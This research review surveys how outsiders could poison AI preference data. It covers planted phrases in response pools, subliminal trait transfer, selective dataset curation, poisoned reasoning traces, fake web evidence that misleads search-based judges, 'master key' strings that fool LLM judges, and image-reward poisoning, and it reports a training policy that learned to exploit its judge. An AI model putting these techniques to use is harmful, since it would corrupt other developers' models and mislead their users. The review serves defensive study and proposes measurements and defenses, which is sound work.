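Researchers have not yet tested whether planted conversations end up in preference data, or how often a stray opinion in a prompt changes a judge's verdict. They could measure the second by having the judge score the same answers with and without the opinion and counting how often the winner changes.

Copying would be easier to study, because some developers publish their preference pairs. Researchers could look for unusual phrases in the prompts, count how often only one of the two answers repeats them, and check whether that answer tends to win. If it rarely wins, or if both answers usually repeat the phrase, copying would matter little in practice.

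Turning a winning answer into a lasting model behavior would then take a new training run. *LLM Hypnosis* comes closest to testing this step, but its simulated attacker chose every label. A fair test of planted text in chat logs would have an AI judge choose the labels, then question the trained model without the planted text in the prompt.

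## Can it get in through other people's models and datasets?

A remark planted in a prompt often cancels out because both answers share the prompt, but text planted in only one answer doesn't. An outsider can supply answers by publishing a model that developers use to write them, or a dataset that already contains them.

### How many answers one model supplies

Developers mix many models in a response pool to vary the style of the responses, as Cui and colleagues did, or their quality, as Ettinger and colleagues did. Mixing limits any one model's share, but the share is still large. The table gives rough shares, assuming the developers drew evenly from each group.

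| Source of answers | How often it answers | Expected number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| One of UltraFeedback's 17 models | 4 prompts in 17 | 15,000 |
| One of the 7 weaker models in Olmo 3's pool | 2 in 7 | 35,700 |
| One of the 15 other models in Olmo 3's pool | 2 in 15 | 16,700 |
| Qwen3 32B in Olmo 3's pairs labeled by rule | Every prompt | 125,000 |

UltraFeedback turns all four answers into pairs, so one model would be on one side of roughly 40,000 of its 340,025 pairs.

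Suppose that one of the 15 stronger models in Olmo 3's pool ends every answer with "Happy growing", and the judge ignores the phrase. The developers pair the best answer with the worst, which usually comes from a weaker model, so the two stronger models answering a prompt mostly compete to be chosen. If the model that adds the phrase wins half the time, the phrase will appear in about 8,300 chosen answers and very few rejected ones. DPO would then make the phrase more likely, although every label is correct. This is honest-label poisoning, and the attacker doesn't have to fool the judge.

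Those pairs would make up about 3% of the 260,000 in Olmo 3's dataset. That is roughly twice the share Sanderson and colleagues needed with a small model, though their attacker could alter the pairs directly. The same trick would work less well in UltraFeedback, because an average model would lose about as often as it won. The phrase would have a clear advantage only if the model were better than most of the pool.

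An attacker could also benefit from having answers rejected. Suppose one weaker model always tells cooks to throw away food that smells off, and the stronger models rarely do. If the judge rejects the weaker model's answers for other reasons, DPO lowers the probability of everything in them, including the safety advice. Filters may not prevent this. When Ettinger and colleagues built the preference data for their reasoning models, they filtered the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, because a bad answer can provide a useful contrast.

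Nobody appears to have published a test of either trick in a response pool with an unpoisoned judge. Tong and colleagues studied models that insert a trigger into their answers, but they had also poisoned the judge.

### Getting a model into the pool

An outsider would first have to persuade developers to use their model. The 22 models in Olmo 3's pool come from seven organizations: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Mistral, 01.AI and the Allen Institute itself, which contributed three earlier OLMo models. None comes from an individual or a little-known group. The cheapest way for an unknown uploader to produce a strong model is to fine-tune someone else's, but developers can use the original instead.

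Planted text may get in more easily through ready-made collections. A developer who reuses a collection like Feuer and Hegde's also accepts the models its compilers chose. An outsider might also change how a well-known model writes by poisoning the public text it learns from. The effect would have to survive that model's training before it could reach anyone else's model.

Some pipelines no longer need outside models for this step. CantoneseLLM v2, for example, learned from its own answers. For their reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues dropped the mixed pool because few open models showed their reasoning. They applied the strong-against-weak rule to all 200,000 prompts, so Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer. This keeps out models from strangers but makes the data depend heavily on one company. A marker in Qwen3 32B could appear on the chosen side of every pair, and no judge would check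 the pairs. Closed developers seldom publish their response pools, so it's hard to say how common either arrangement is.

### A style that the judge likes

A model in the pool could also win more comparisons because of its style, and length is not the only trait that helps. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that judges favor their own answers and text that resembles their training data. In Olmo 3, GPT-4.1 was both the judge and a member of the pool, so it sometimes scored its own answers.

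An attacker who knew the judge could train a model to write like it. That style would help get a marker such as "Happy growing" into more chosen answers, though it would do the attacker little good by itself. Olmo 3's limit on length differences would remove only the part of this advantage that comes from length.

### Hidden traces

A model might also pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, yet it may start naming cats as its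 favorite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but with the open model Qwen2.5-7B it appeared for only four animals. Nief and colleagues produced it for several more animals, using 10,000 examples per dataset. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about favorite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers in one of their settings.

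The effect was fragile, however. The 50.4% came from a test that used the same standing instruction as the training, a line telling the model that it is Qwen. Without that line, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers train instead of the whole model. Nief and colleagues saw little or no effect when the adapter was too small or too large, or when they trained all the weights, and they called the effect an artifact of the method. That description is probably too strong, because later experiments recovered the effect even when training all the weights, by adjusting the learning rate and using far more data.

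The main obstacle for an attacker is that the teacher and student usually need the same base model, meaning the same starting weights. *Phantom Transfer* notes that training Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o had almost no effect, although its own variant, which uses ordinary text, works across model families. Ettinger and colleagues trained their base model from scratch, so a hidden trace of the original kind in most of their pool would probably have no effect. A small company that fine-tunes a popular open model is more exposed, because an attacker can start from the same model.

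Those experiments used ordinary fine-tuning data written entirely by the biased teacher, with no judge or preference pairs. In a response pool, a single model writes only a minority of the answers, and DPO learns from the difference between two answers instead of copying one.

Two other experiments did use a judge, but the judge itself had the trait. In Magistrali and colleagues' experiment, a neutral student writes five number sequences for each prompt, and a judge instructed to love cats picks the best and the worst. Each pair gives the student only one bit of information from the judge, whereas a teacher's own text can carry hundreds. After DPO, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points above a control's, and swapping the labels moved it to 7.9 points below. The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Magistrali and colleagues took the judge's preferences from its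 internal probabilities and made only a preliminary test of judges that write out a verdict, as most real ones do.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge's scores could also pass a trait to a student model during GRPO. The student wrote invented syllables or numbers, and its reward was the probability that the judge would have written the same text. Kim and Choi compared students whose judges preferred different animals, across 48 combinations of model, method and animal pair. Two combinations failed a validity check, and the animal preference clearly passed to the student in 17 of the other 46.

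The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7%, and in many cases the student's answers did not change. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Olmo 3's policy and its live judge, a Qwen model, come from different families, so this route probably matters little there. An outsider would also have to change the judge before using it.

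### A dataset that is honest pair by pair

A developer who reuses a public preference dataset whole also adopts the uploader's labels, so the uploader doesn't need to sway a judge. Crude tampering would be easy to spot, since anyone can read the pairs and see that the wrong answer won. But an uploader can also change what a model learns from the dataset without altering any pair, by choosing which pairs to include.

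Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, call their method logit-linear selection. It starts with an instruction *s* that describes the behavior the attacker wants, such as answering in Spanish. For a prompt *x* with chosen answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, a teacher model gives the pair a score:

w = [log p(y₊ | x, s) − log p(y₋ | x, s)] − [log p(y₊ | x) − log p(y₋ | x)]

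The first bracket measures how strongly the teacher favors the chosen answer with the instruction, and the second measures this without it. If the instruction raises the value from 2.0 to 2.1, the pair scores 0.1. Most pairs have nothing to do with Spanish, but nearly all of them score slightly above or below zero. If a dataset contains only pairs whose scores have the same sign, thousands of these small effects add up.

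Aden-Ali and colleagues trained a model on the highest-scoring pairs from a preference dataset that contained no Spanish, and the model answered in Spanish. The method also worked when the teacher and the student came from different model families, unlike in the original number experiments.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeated the exercise with more worrying traits, sycophancy and misalignment. It used a 1-billion-parameter model to score 740,000 pairs from the Tulu 2.5 preference data and kept 25,000. Every student model tested showed more of the selected trait after DPO on those pairs than after DPO on a random subset.

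This is the closest published evidence that an outsider could steer preference training through a dataset, because the attacker needs no false labels and no access to the developer's systems. It does not show that planted text can sway a judge, since the labels already existed. The developer would also have to use the attacker's selection much as published, because mixing it with other data would dilute its effect. The attack would not have affected Olmo 3's non-reasoning model, because Ettinger and colleagues took 22,303 prompts from UltraFeedback but collected new answers and labels.

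### Poisoned reasoning

Many developers also reuse public datasets for the supervised fine-tuning that comes before preference training. Some of these datasets contain reasoning traces, a model's written steps toward an answer. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) asked what an attacker could do by altering only the traces, not the questions or the correct final answers.

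Researchers rewrote the reasoning traces of ten chemistry problems in s1K, a set of 1,000 reasoning problems, so that they mentioned an invented textbook. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the whole set. When asked which books to use for studying organic chemistry, the model recommended the invented one 79% of the time, which it had never done before the fine-tuning. It did not mention the book in answers on other subjects.

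The attack also reached subjects that the poisoned problems did not cover. Chemistry traces that mentioned a particular VPN service led the model to recommend it in 69% of answers about online privacy. False beliefs were harder to plant, and traces exaggerating the anonymity that VPNs provide affected 22% of answers. The attack had its highest success rate, 98%, when 200 altered examples among 20,000 coding problems taught the model to import a software library under a wrong name. An attacker could publish malicious code under that name.

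Chaudhari and colleagues argue that developers would adopt such a dataset because it improves their models, with accuracy on a mathematics test rising from 78.0% to 88.2%. But that gain is relative to the same model before any reasoning training, and accuracy hardly changed with the amount of poison. The clean s1K would have helped about as much, so developers would have no reason to choose the attacker's copy. An attacker would do better to release a new dataset that people want for its own sake. OpenThoughts-114k, one of the most popular reasoning datasets, had about 76,000 downloads a month, which shows there is demand.

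Olmo 3 shows how much outside text can enter this way. About 753,000 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model came from the mathematics part of OpenThoughts3, a later dataset in the same series. Ettinger and colleagues kept the complete published traces and regenerated the others. However, they dropped the ShareGPT prompts from another dataset because of "questionable provenance".

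*Thought-Transfer* studies ordinary fine-tuning, and its attack doesn't involve a judge. Chaudhari and colleagues then trained a poisoned 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack's success rate fell from 60% to 56% after one pass and 51% after two. The model's mathematics score also fell, from 63.8% to 51.2%, so general damage to the model may explain some of the drop in attack success.

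The result could still matter for AI feedback, because a poisoned reasoning dataset could teach a model a habit, much as Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuning data did, and a live judge could then strengthen it. No published experiment appears to have combined these two steps.

### Altering the labels after the judge has finished

A compromised training tool could change the data after the developer has prepared it. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, simulated a tool that uses a hidden classifier to find hate speech in the user's preference data, then swaps the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs before training the reward model. In tests on two small reward models, swapping every such pair reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% in one and from 66.7% to 63.4% in the other. The second model lost less than a percentage point when the tool swapped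 half of the pairs, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the tampering.

This attack requires control of the code, which a strictly outside attacker doesn't have. An outsider would have to publish a tool that developers adopt, or get a malicious change into a popular one. TRL, a widely used library, had more than 8 million downloads by Entezami and Naseh's count. The attack would corrupt labels from people as easily as labels from an AI judge, but a developer can defend against it simply by keeping a copy of the original labels and comparing it with the labels the tool used.

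## Judges that search the web

Some judges look up web pages before they decide, so an outsider can influence a label by publishing false evidence. Keeping a copy of the original labels doesn't help if a web page misled the judge that made them.

Developers have judges search the web because a judge working from its own impressions can reward answers that merely sound right. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B against a judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 10, and the share of false claims in the model's longer answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. When they instead trained it against a judge that compared answers with web pages, the share fell to 37.5%.

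Research reports need even more checking. The judge in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compares each claim with the page that the report cites for it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepFact* that this is not enough, because the cited page may be outdated or disputed. Their checker runs its own Google searches, summarizes what it finds, asks follow-up questions about each document, and searches again if the evidence is thin. Specialists with PhD-level training were right only 60.8% of the time when they judged such claims in their own fields without help.

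### From a search to a preference pair

Chen and colleagues tested several training methods, one of which builds preference pairs for DPO. They took prompts from WildChat and had GPT-4.1 select those whose logged answers contained checkable facts. For each prompt they searched Google, using a reference answer (apparently the logged one) as the query, and saved up to ten pages. They dropped prompts with fewer than three pages. The labeling then works as follows:

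1. The model in training writes eight answers to the prompt.
2. The judge, Qwen3-32B, splits each answer into checkable claims.
3. A keyword search finds the four passages in the saved pages that best match each claim.
4. The judge reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.
5. Each answer's score is the percentage of its claims that the judge accepts. The two answers with the largest gap become the pair, as long as their lengths differ by less than 10%.

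The method that brought false claims down to 37.5% uses the same saved pages but no pairs. The judge compares a whole answer with eight passages and scores the answer 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. GRPO then trains the model on these scores.

RewardAgent, presented in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), lists the facts on which two answers disagree, writes search queries about them, gathers evidence and scores both answers. Peng and colleagues also used it to relabel UltraFeedback for DPO. By default, its evidence comes from the language model's own memory, which a newly planted page cannot change. Using Google search instead lowered its average accuracy on their benchmarks from 72.5% to 70.3%, perhaps because the results contained irrelevant material.

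### How searching helps an attacker

A planted page can influence a searching judge without entering a training corpus, so it doesn't have to get through the crawling and filtering applied to pretraining text. It only has to appear in the search results when the developer collects evidence, and the attacker can delete it afterward. Each finished preference pair would contain two ordinary answers and a label, so someone inspecting the data would find no planted text.

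The attacker may also know what the developer will search for, because WildChat's questions and logged answers are public. An attacker could plant the question by asking a free chatbot about a subject that few pages cover, and then publish pages about it. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

Evidence, unlike a remark in the prompt, can support a claim that only one answer makes. Suppose a prompt asks whether a pan from Brightwell, an invented brand, can go in the dishwasher. The maker recommends on its website that the pan be washed by hand. Answer A repeats this advice, and answer B says the pan is dishwasher-safe. Each answer also makes four other claims that the saved pages support. The judge accepts all five of A's claims and four of B's, so A wins by 100% to 80%.

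A reseller then publishes several pages claiming that the coating survived hundreds of wash cycles. If passages from these pages fill the four places for that claim, the judge may accept B's statement and reject A's. B would then win 100% to 80%, although the reseller misled the judge about only one claim. This is deceived-label poisoning, and neither answer contains unusual wording.

The method that looks for contradictions might give a different result. If its eight passages include both the maker's advice and the reseller's claims, each answer contradicts something and both may score 0. GRPO would then have no difference in score to learn from, so the reseller would have kept the model from learning the correct answer but not taught it the false one. To make B win, the reseller would have to keep the maker's advice out of the passages or get the judge to reject it.

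The reseller's pages are false evidence, meaning claims that a person might also believe. A page could instead contain instructions to the judge, such as a line telling automated graders which answer to accept. A person would ignore that line, and a filter could search for it. False evidence is harder to filter because it can look like any other product page.

### What planted pages have done to other systems

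Most of the evidence comes from systems that answer users' questions rather than judges that label data. Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds passages related to a question and gives them to a language model as context. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false passages per question to databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. On 100 questions from each of three collections, a system using Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 91% to 99% of the time.

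For the attack to work, the search had to find the false passages, and those passages had to mislead the model. Since the system read only five passages per question, the planted ones usually made up all five. The attack succeeded less often when the system read more than five, because it then read genuine passages too.

Zou and colleagues put their passages directly into the database. On the live web, a planted page must also rank highly in the search results, according to *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026). An attacker could get around this by corrupting the model that ranks the documents, as Tong and colleagues did in one experiment, but that requires more than publishing a page.

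An attacker can comment on a page that already ranks well, which is easier than getting a new page to rank. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. The same Reddit threads and other editable pages kept appearing for related questions. The researchers intercepted the search results of three open systems and edited the preview of one such page, adding about 13 words that promoted an invented product, service or business.

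Searches returned the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the system. When they did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented name, or 22% to 37% of all reports. The attack also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads and the planted text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved. An invented roadside-assistance service got into 45% to 100% of the reports whose searches returned the altered page, compared with 0% to 30% for an invented cryptocurrency investment.

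Zhang and colleagues changed nothing on the live web, but others have. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a demonstration on Chinese state television in which an industry insider generated more than ten fake articles about a fitness wristband with impossible specifications. Within days, two AI models ranked the wristband highly. CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that the company Lasso Security got a fabricated medical claim into AI answers using an ordinary-looking website with no hidden instructions. The attack succeeded up to 98% of the time in some cases, though that figure is a poor guide to how often a typical attempt works.

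Fact-checking systems are closer to a searching judge, because they also return a verdict on a claim. In *Fact2Fiction*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked a simple checker that searches for the whole claim and two more advanced ones that break it into smaller questions. They used only claims that the checker had judged correctly before the attack. For each claim, they planted roughly 8 to 66 texts, equal to 1% to 8% of the clean evidence. The table shows how often the verdict flipped between true and false for the simple checker and for DEFAME, one of the advanced ones.

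| Planted text | Simple checker, 1% | Simple checker, 8% | DEFAME, 1% | DEFAME, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false claim itself, or a denial of the true one | 24.2% | 26.8% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| An instruction to give a certain verdict | 34.7% | 40.0% | 19.3% | 21.2% |
| False evidence about the whole claim (PoisonedRAG) | 42.4% | 57.4% | 33.5% | 42.4% |
| False evidence about each smaller question (Fact2Fiction) | 43.4% | 65.7% | 42.4% | 63.6% |

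Splitting the claim into smaller questions gave some protection against general false evidence, but much less against false evidence written for each question. Planted instructions were less dangerous than false evidence in this setting. They did little better against DEFAME than the bare claim, even though they made up more than 40% of the texts it retrieved. Its language model, GPT-4o-mini, seems to have mostly ignored them.

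The attackers could also read the checker's explanation of its original verdict, which they could not do with a developer's private judge. When they stopped using the explanations to decide where to concentrate their texts, their success rate against DEFAME fell from 42.4% to 34.6% at the 1% level. At 8% it fell only from 63.6% to 59.6%, so hiding the explanations would protect less against an attacker who can plant many texts.

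These results probably overstate the risk to preference labels. Like Zou and colleagues, He and colleagues put their texts directly into the evidence collection. Also, a reversed verdict on one claim changes a preference label only if the two answers disagree about that claim and are otherwise close in quality.

### Possible defenses

A developer could restrict the judge to trusted sources. In one research system, Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites with user-written content, including Reddit and Wikipedia. The average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though they caution that the score is not very sensitive to the choice of sources. Blocking these sites would keep out comments planted there but not the reseller's own pages. A short list of approved sites would keep out both, but those sites might have nothing about Brightwell pans, and Chen and colleagues'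 pipeline discards prompts with too little evidence.

Rating each page separately would keep more of the web available. The system in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) marks some search results as suspicious and uses them only as a fallback. Such ratings may not be reliable yet, since *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) found existing safeguards largely ineffective against ordinary-looking pages written to spread misinformation through AI search, although a lightweight defense it tested substantially reduced the attacks' success. Filtering out awkward text could backfire, because in Zhang and colleagues' test the planted comments read more smoothly than the genuine ones.

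Another defense is to require several independent sources. This should help with disputed facts, since *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when more planted passages than correct ones are retrieved. But the wristband demonstration shows that one person can quickly produce ten sources that agree, so counting sources would help little unless the developer could tell that they were independent. It would also do little against an invented product that no genuine page mentions, since nothing contradicts the false claim.

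Chen and colleagues saved their pages mainly to make training faster, but saved copies also improve security. According to *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025), changes to the web make grading rubrics hard to keep stable. With a saved copy, a developer can see exactly what the judge read and run the check again, and pages published later can't affect the labels. But a saved copy also preserves a planted comment that moderators later delete, much as an official Wikipedia copy can preserve a badly timed edit. Searching again a few weeks later and rechecking the pairs whose evidence had disappeared would catch some of these cases.

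### What would have to be measured

Chen and colleagues released their code and data, so researchers could run much of the missing experiment offline. They could add false passages to private copies of the saved pages, have the judge score the same eight answers again, and count how often the chosen answer changed. They would also need to repeat the scoring without the false passages, because a judge may not give the same verdict twice. Varying how many of the four passages per claim were false would show whether the attacker needs a majority. A judge that relied only on its memory could score the same answers for comparison.

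Measuring how often a planted page reaches the judge is harder. Sites with user-written content supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that Zhang and colleagues' three open systems retrieved, but only 0.4% of the citations in OpenAI's research reports. Researchers could count how many of the pages Chen and colleagues saved came from such sites. They could also publish new pages with accurate, uniquely worded text and check whether searches based on public prompts find them.

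The last quantity is how many pairs one page can reverse. Suppose a page appears in the evidence for ten prompts, the paired answers disagree about the false claim in four of them, and the judge changes its choice in two. Matching the 200 poisoned examples in Hillel and colleagues' main experiment would then take 100 such pages, each affecting different prompts. A page about a subject that comes up in hundreds of prompts would reverse far more pairs, but it would probably face more competition in the search results.

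## Does planted text change a judge's verdict?

Most judges read a prompt and some answers and do not search the web, so an outsider who wants to sway them has to get text into one of the answers. The outsider writes that text in advance, without knowing which judge will read it, what instructions the judge will have, or what the rival answer will be.

### Right labels and wrong labels

Suppose a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge, and the correct answer is about a week. An attacker who wants models to pick up the phrase "as any good cook knows" submits the answer "About a week, as any good cook knows". The rival answer says a month. The judge picks the attacker's answer, as a careful person would. This is honest-label poisoning, because the answer wins for being correct and the phrase enters the preference data with it.

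A different attacker wants models to say that eggs keep for a month. This attacker's answer makes that false claim and adds that the Hartwell Institute, which does not exist, found no spoilage before day 30. The rival answer says a week. If the citation leads the judge to pick the false answer, this is deceived-label poisoning, which requires that the judge prefers the planted answer, that it would not have done so without the planted text, and that a careful person does not prefer it.

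Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, propose a measure that separates the two cases. They call an attack "clean-label" if a person would give each poisoned example the same label. They name the measure human label disagreement, although their formula adds one whenever the labels match. A person would also choose the answer with the cook's phrase, so that label is clean. A person who knew about eggs would reject the Hartwell answer, so that label is not clean, even though the attacker never changed it.

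Because asking people is expensive, researchers usually check only that the attacker's change is too small for a person to notice. Fendley and colleagues point out that this check works poorly for text, where adding the word "no" can reverse a sentence. The Hartwell citation is also a small change, only one sentence long.

Nearly tied pairs are harder to classify. When both answers give a week, a careful person would call a tie. If the judge picks the one with the cook's phrase because of that phrase, the label is wrong by both definitions, but nobody inspecting the pair would object to it. Such pairs may be common, since UltraFeedback's annotators often disagreed with each other.

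### False citations, length and polish

An attacker who doesn't know the judge can try features that tend to persuade any reader. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested several of these on three recent models. In one test, they added fabricated citations only to the wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer in 78.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 71.2% for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Google's smaller Gemma 4 26B, which is about what guessing would achieve.

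Some of these mistakes were unrelated to the citations, because a judge can believe a misconception without one. But when Yin and colleagues warned the judges about fake authority, accuracy rose to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%, which suggests that the citations caused many of the errors. The warning may help less in practice, because the cited answer in this test was always wrong, so a judge that distrusted every citation would have scored perfectly. Asking Claude to review its own verdicts helped less than the warning, correcting only 28 of 106 mistakes. Claude typically recognized that the citation was fake but concluded that its verdict had not been biased.

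Other features had less effect. The three judges were correct 92% to 99% of the time when the wrong answer was worded confidently and the right one hesitantly, and 91% to 98% of the time when the wrong answer had professional formatting. Extra length led Gemma to pick the wrong answer in nearly a quarter of pairs, but the other two judges in only 5% or 6%.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, separated persuasion from ordinary mistakes. They started with pairs of answers that people had already ranked, then had a language model add a feature to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. They counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The table shows five of their 18 judges, and the last one listed is a reward model.

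| Judge | Citations | Extra length | Attractive formatting | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.0% |

Formatting changed far more verdicts here than in Yin and colleagues' formatting test, which used arithmetic problems. It probably matters more when no answer is clearly right.

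These figures overstate what an outsider could do, because Zhou and colleagues edited both answers, and an outsider cannot make the rival answer shorter or plainer. Some verdicts also changed from wrong to right. Across all 12 biases tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of 93 correct verdicts out of 4,504. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times, so its verdicts changed mostly in one direction. Many of Claude's changes may have been noise in close calls.

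Two other experiments found that generic persuasion did little or backfired. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) used Command R+, a large Cohere model, to score single answers out of 10. Answers from a smaller Cohere model averaged 7.29. The average rose to 7.31 when the answers were made longer, 7.32 when they included a claim that most people would give them top marks, and 7.40 when they cited an invented book. The same additions slightly lowered the scores of a stronger model's answers.

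In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score answers with added biases. The judges mostly marked these answers down. Adding an incorrect or irrelevant authority reference cut the average score GPT-4o gave from 9.12 to 3.94 out of 10, while padding cut it only to 8.78. The researchers had chosen questions whose plain answers already scored near the top, so the test could detect a penalty much more easily than a gain. The 3.94 is also puzzling because, during preparation, they had kept only altered answers that GPT-4o scored at least 9.

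The kind of citation may explain part of the disagreement. Yin and colleagues' citations supported a false claim that many people already believe, while Gao and colleagues' references could be irrelevant to the answer, which a judge can detect without knowing the facts. If so, the Hartwell citation is more likely to sway a judge than a famous name added to an unrelated answer, and it would work best on subjects the judge knows little about.

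### Answers with nothing in them

Some judges also accept text that makes no argument. Zhao and colleagues discovered this in the collapsed training run mentioned earlier, in which the policy learned to write only opening phrases. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution and replied yes or no. As the policy learned to exploit the judge, its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

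The researchers then tested ten such answers, which they called master keys: a blank space, three punctuation marks, three stock openings, and the word "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None contains any part of a solution, so a judge should reject them all. The table shows how often judges accepted them, averaged over the ten keys.

| Judge | General-subject questions | Competition mathematics (MATH) | All five benchmarks |
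|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 78.7% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 25.6% | 12.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 6.3% | 6.0% |

Claude's best result was 0.7%, but on MATH it accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time, so a judge that looks safe on one kind of question may not be safe on another. Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters had the best combination of accuracy and resistance to planted text.

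The usual ways to make a judge more careful gave mixed results. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. This cut its false-positive rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on the general-subject questions but raised it from 87.6% to 95.5% on grade-school arithmetic. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt eliminated the arithmetic errors but lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1% on another set of general questions.

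The retraining mentioned earlier worked better. The researchers took 20,000 examples from a judge's training set and had GPT-4o-mini answer them again. They kept only the first sentence of each answer, labeled it wrong, and made sure that none matched the ten keys. They then added these examples to the original 160,000. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the keys 0.1% of the time on average and agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did.

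Newer open judges still have the weakness. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested models including Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.3-70B. Across four benchmarks, Qwen3-30B accepted at least one of the ten keys on 79% to 98% of questions, and Llama-3.3-70B did so on 33% to 99%. These figures are higher than Zhao and colleagues' averages partly because a question counts if the judge accepts any of the ten keys.

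Li and colleagues also searched for new strings that a model might plausibly write. They tested six general-purpose judges on four benchmarks, and in 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90% of questions had at least one string that fooled the judge. These rates count a success by any of many strings, 936 in one case. The median rate for a single string was 30.3%, and an outsider who writes one phrase in advance should expect a rate closer to that.

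In those tests the string replaced the whole answer, which a planted phrase normally would not do. When Li and colleagues added the strings to a complete but wrong solution, Qwen and Gemma judges accepted it at most 23% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B accepted it 27.5% of the time. Omni-Judge, a specialized judge, accepted it 58.1% of the time, and Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge never did. These experiments used yes-or-no judges, so they do not show how often a bad answer with such a string would beat a good one in a preference pair.

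### Honest labels in image training

The closest demonstrations of honest-label poisoning involve images, where an attacker can hide a marker in changes too small to see.

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, used a method called BadReward to attack models that draw pictures from text. In one case the attacker wants the model to draw strawberries whenever somebody asks for fruit. The attacker submits a good picture and a poor one for a fruit prompt. Neither contains strawberries, but small pixel changes to the good one make an image encoder, which turns pictures into numbers for the reward model, encode it as if it contained them. People choose the good picture because it looks better, and the reward model learns to favor strawberries.

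Three raters judged each of 120 such pairs, and the altered picture won 91.67% of them. The raters flagged fewer than 1% of the altered pictures as suspicious. After DPO training with 2% of the pairs poisoned, one image model drew strawberries in 96.88% of its fruit pictures, up from 6.25%. An attempt to make the same model draw cats in anime style mostly failed, perhaps because it had almost never drawn cats that way before.

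Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, attacked models that answer questions about pictures. One of their poisoned pairs shows a green traffic light and asks its color, with "green" as the chosen answer and "red" as the rejected one. The label is correct, but the attacker has altered the picture so that training on the pair pushes the model toward calling red lights green. Adding about 250 such pairs to 12,283 clean ones made a 2-billion-parameter model call red lights green in 98% of test pictures. It still identified green lights correctly 97.2% of the time. The attack worked about as well as swapping the labels in ordinary pictures, which succeeded 98.5% of the time.

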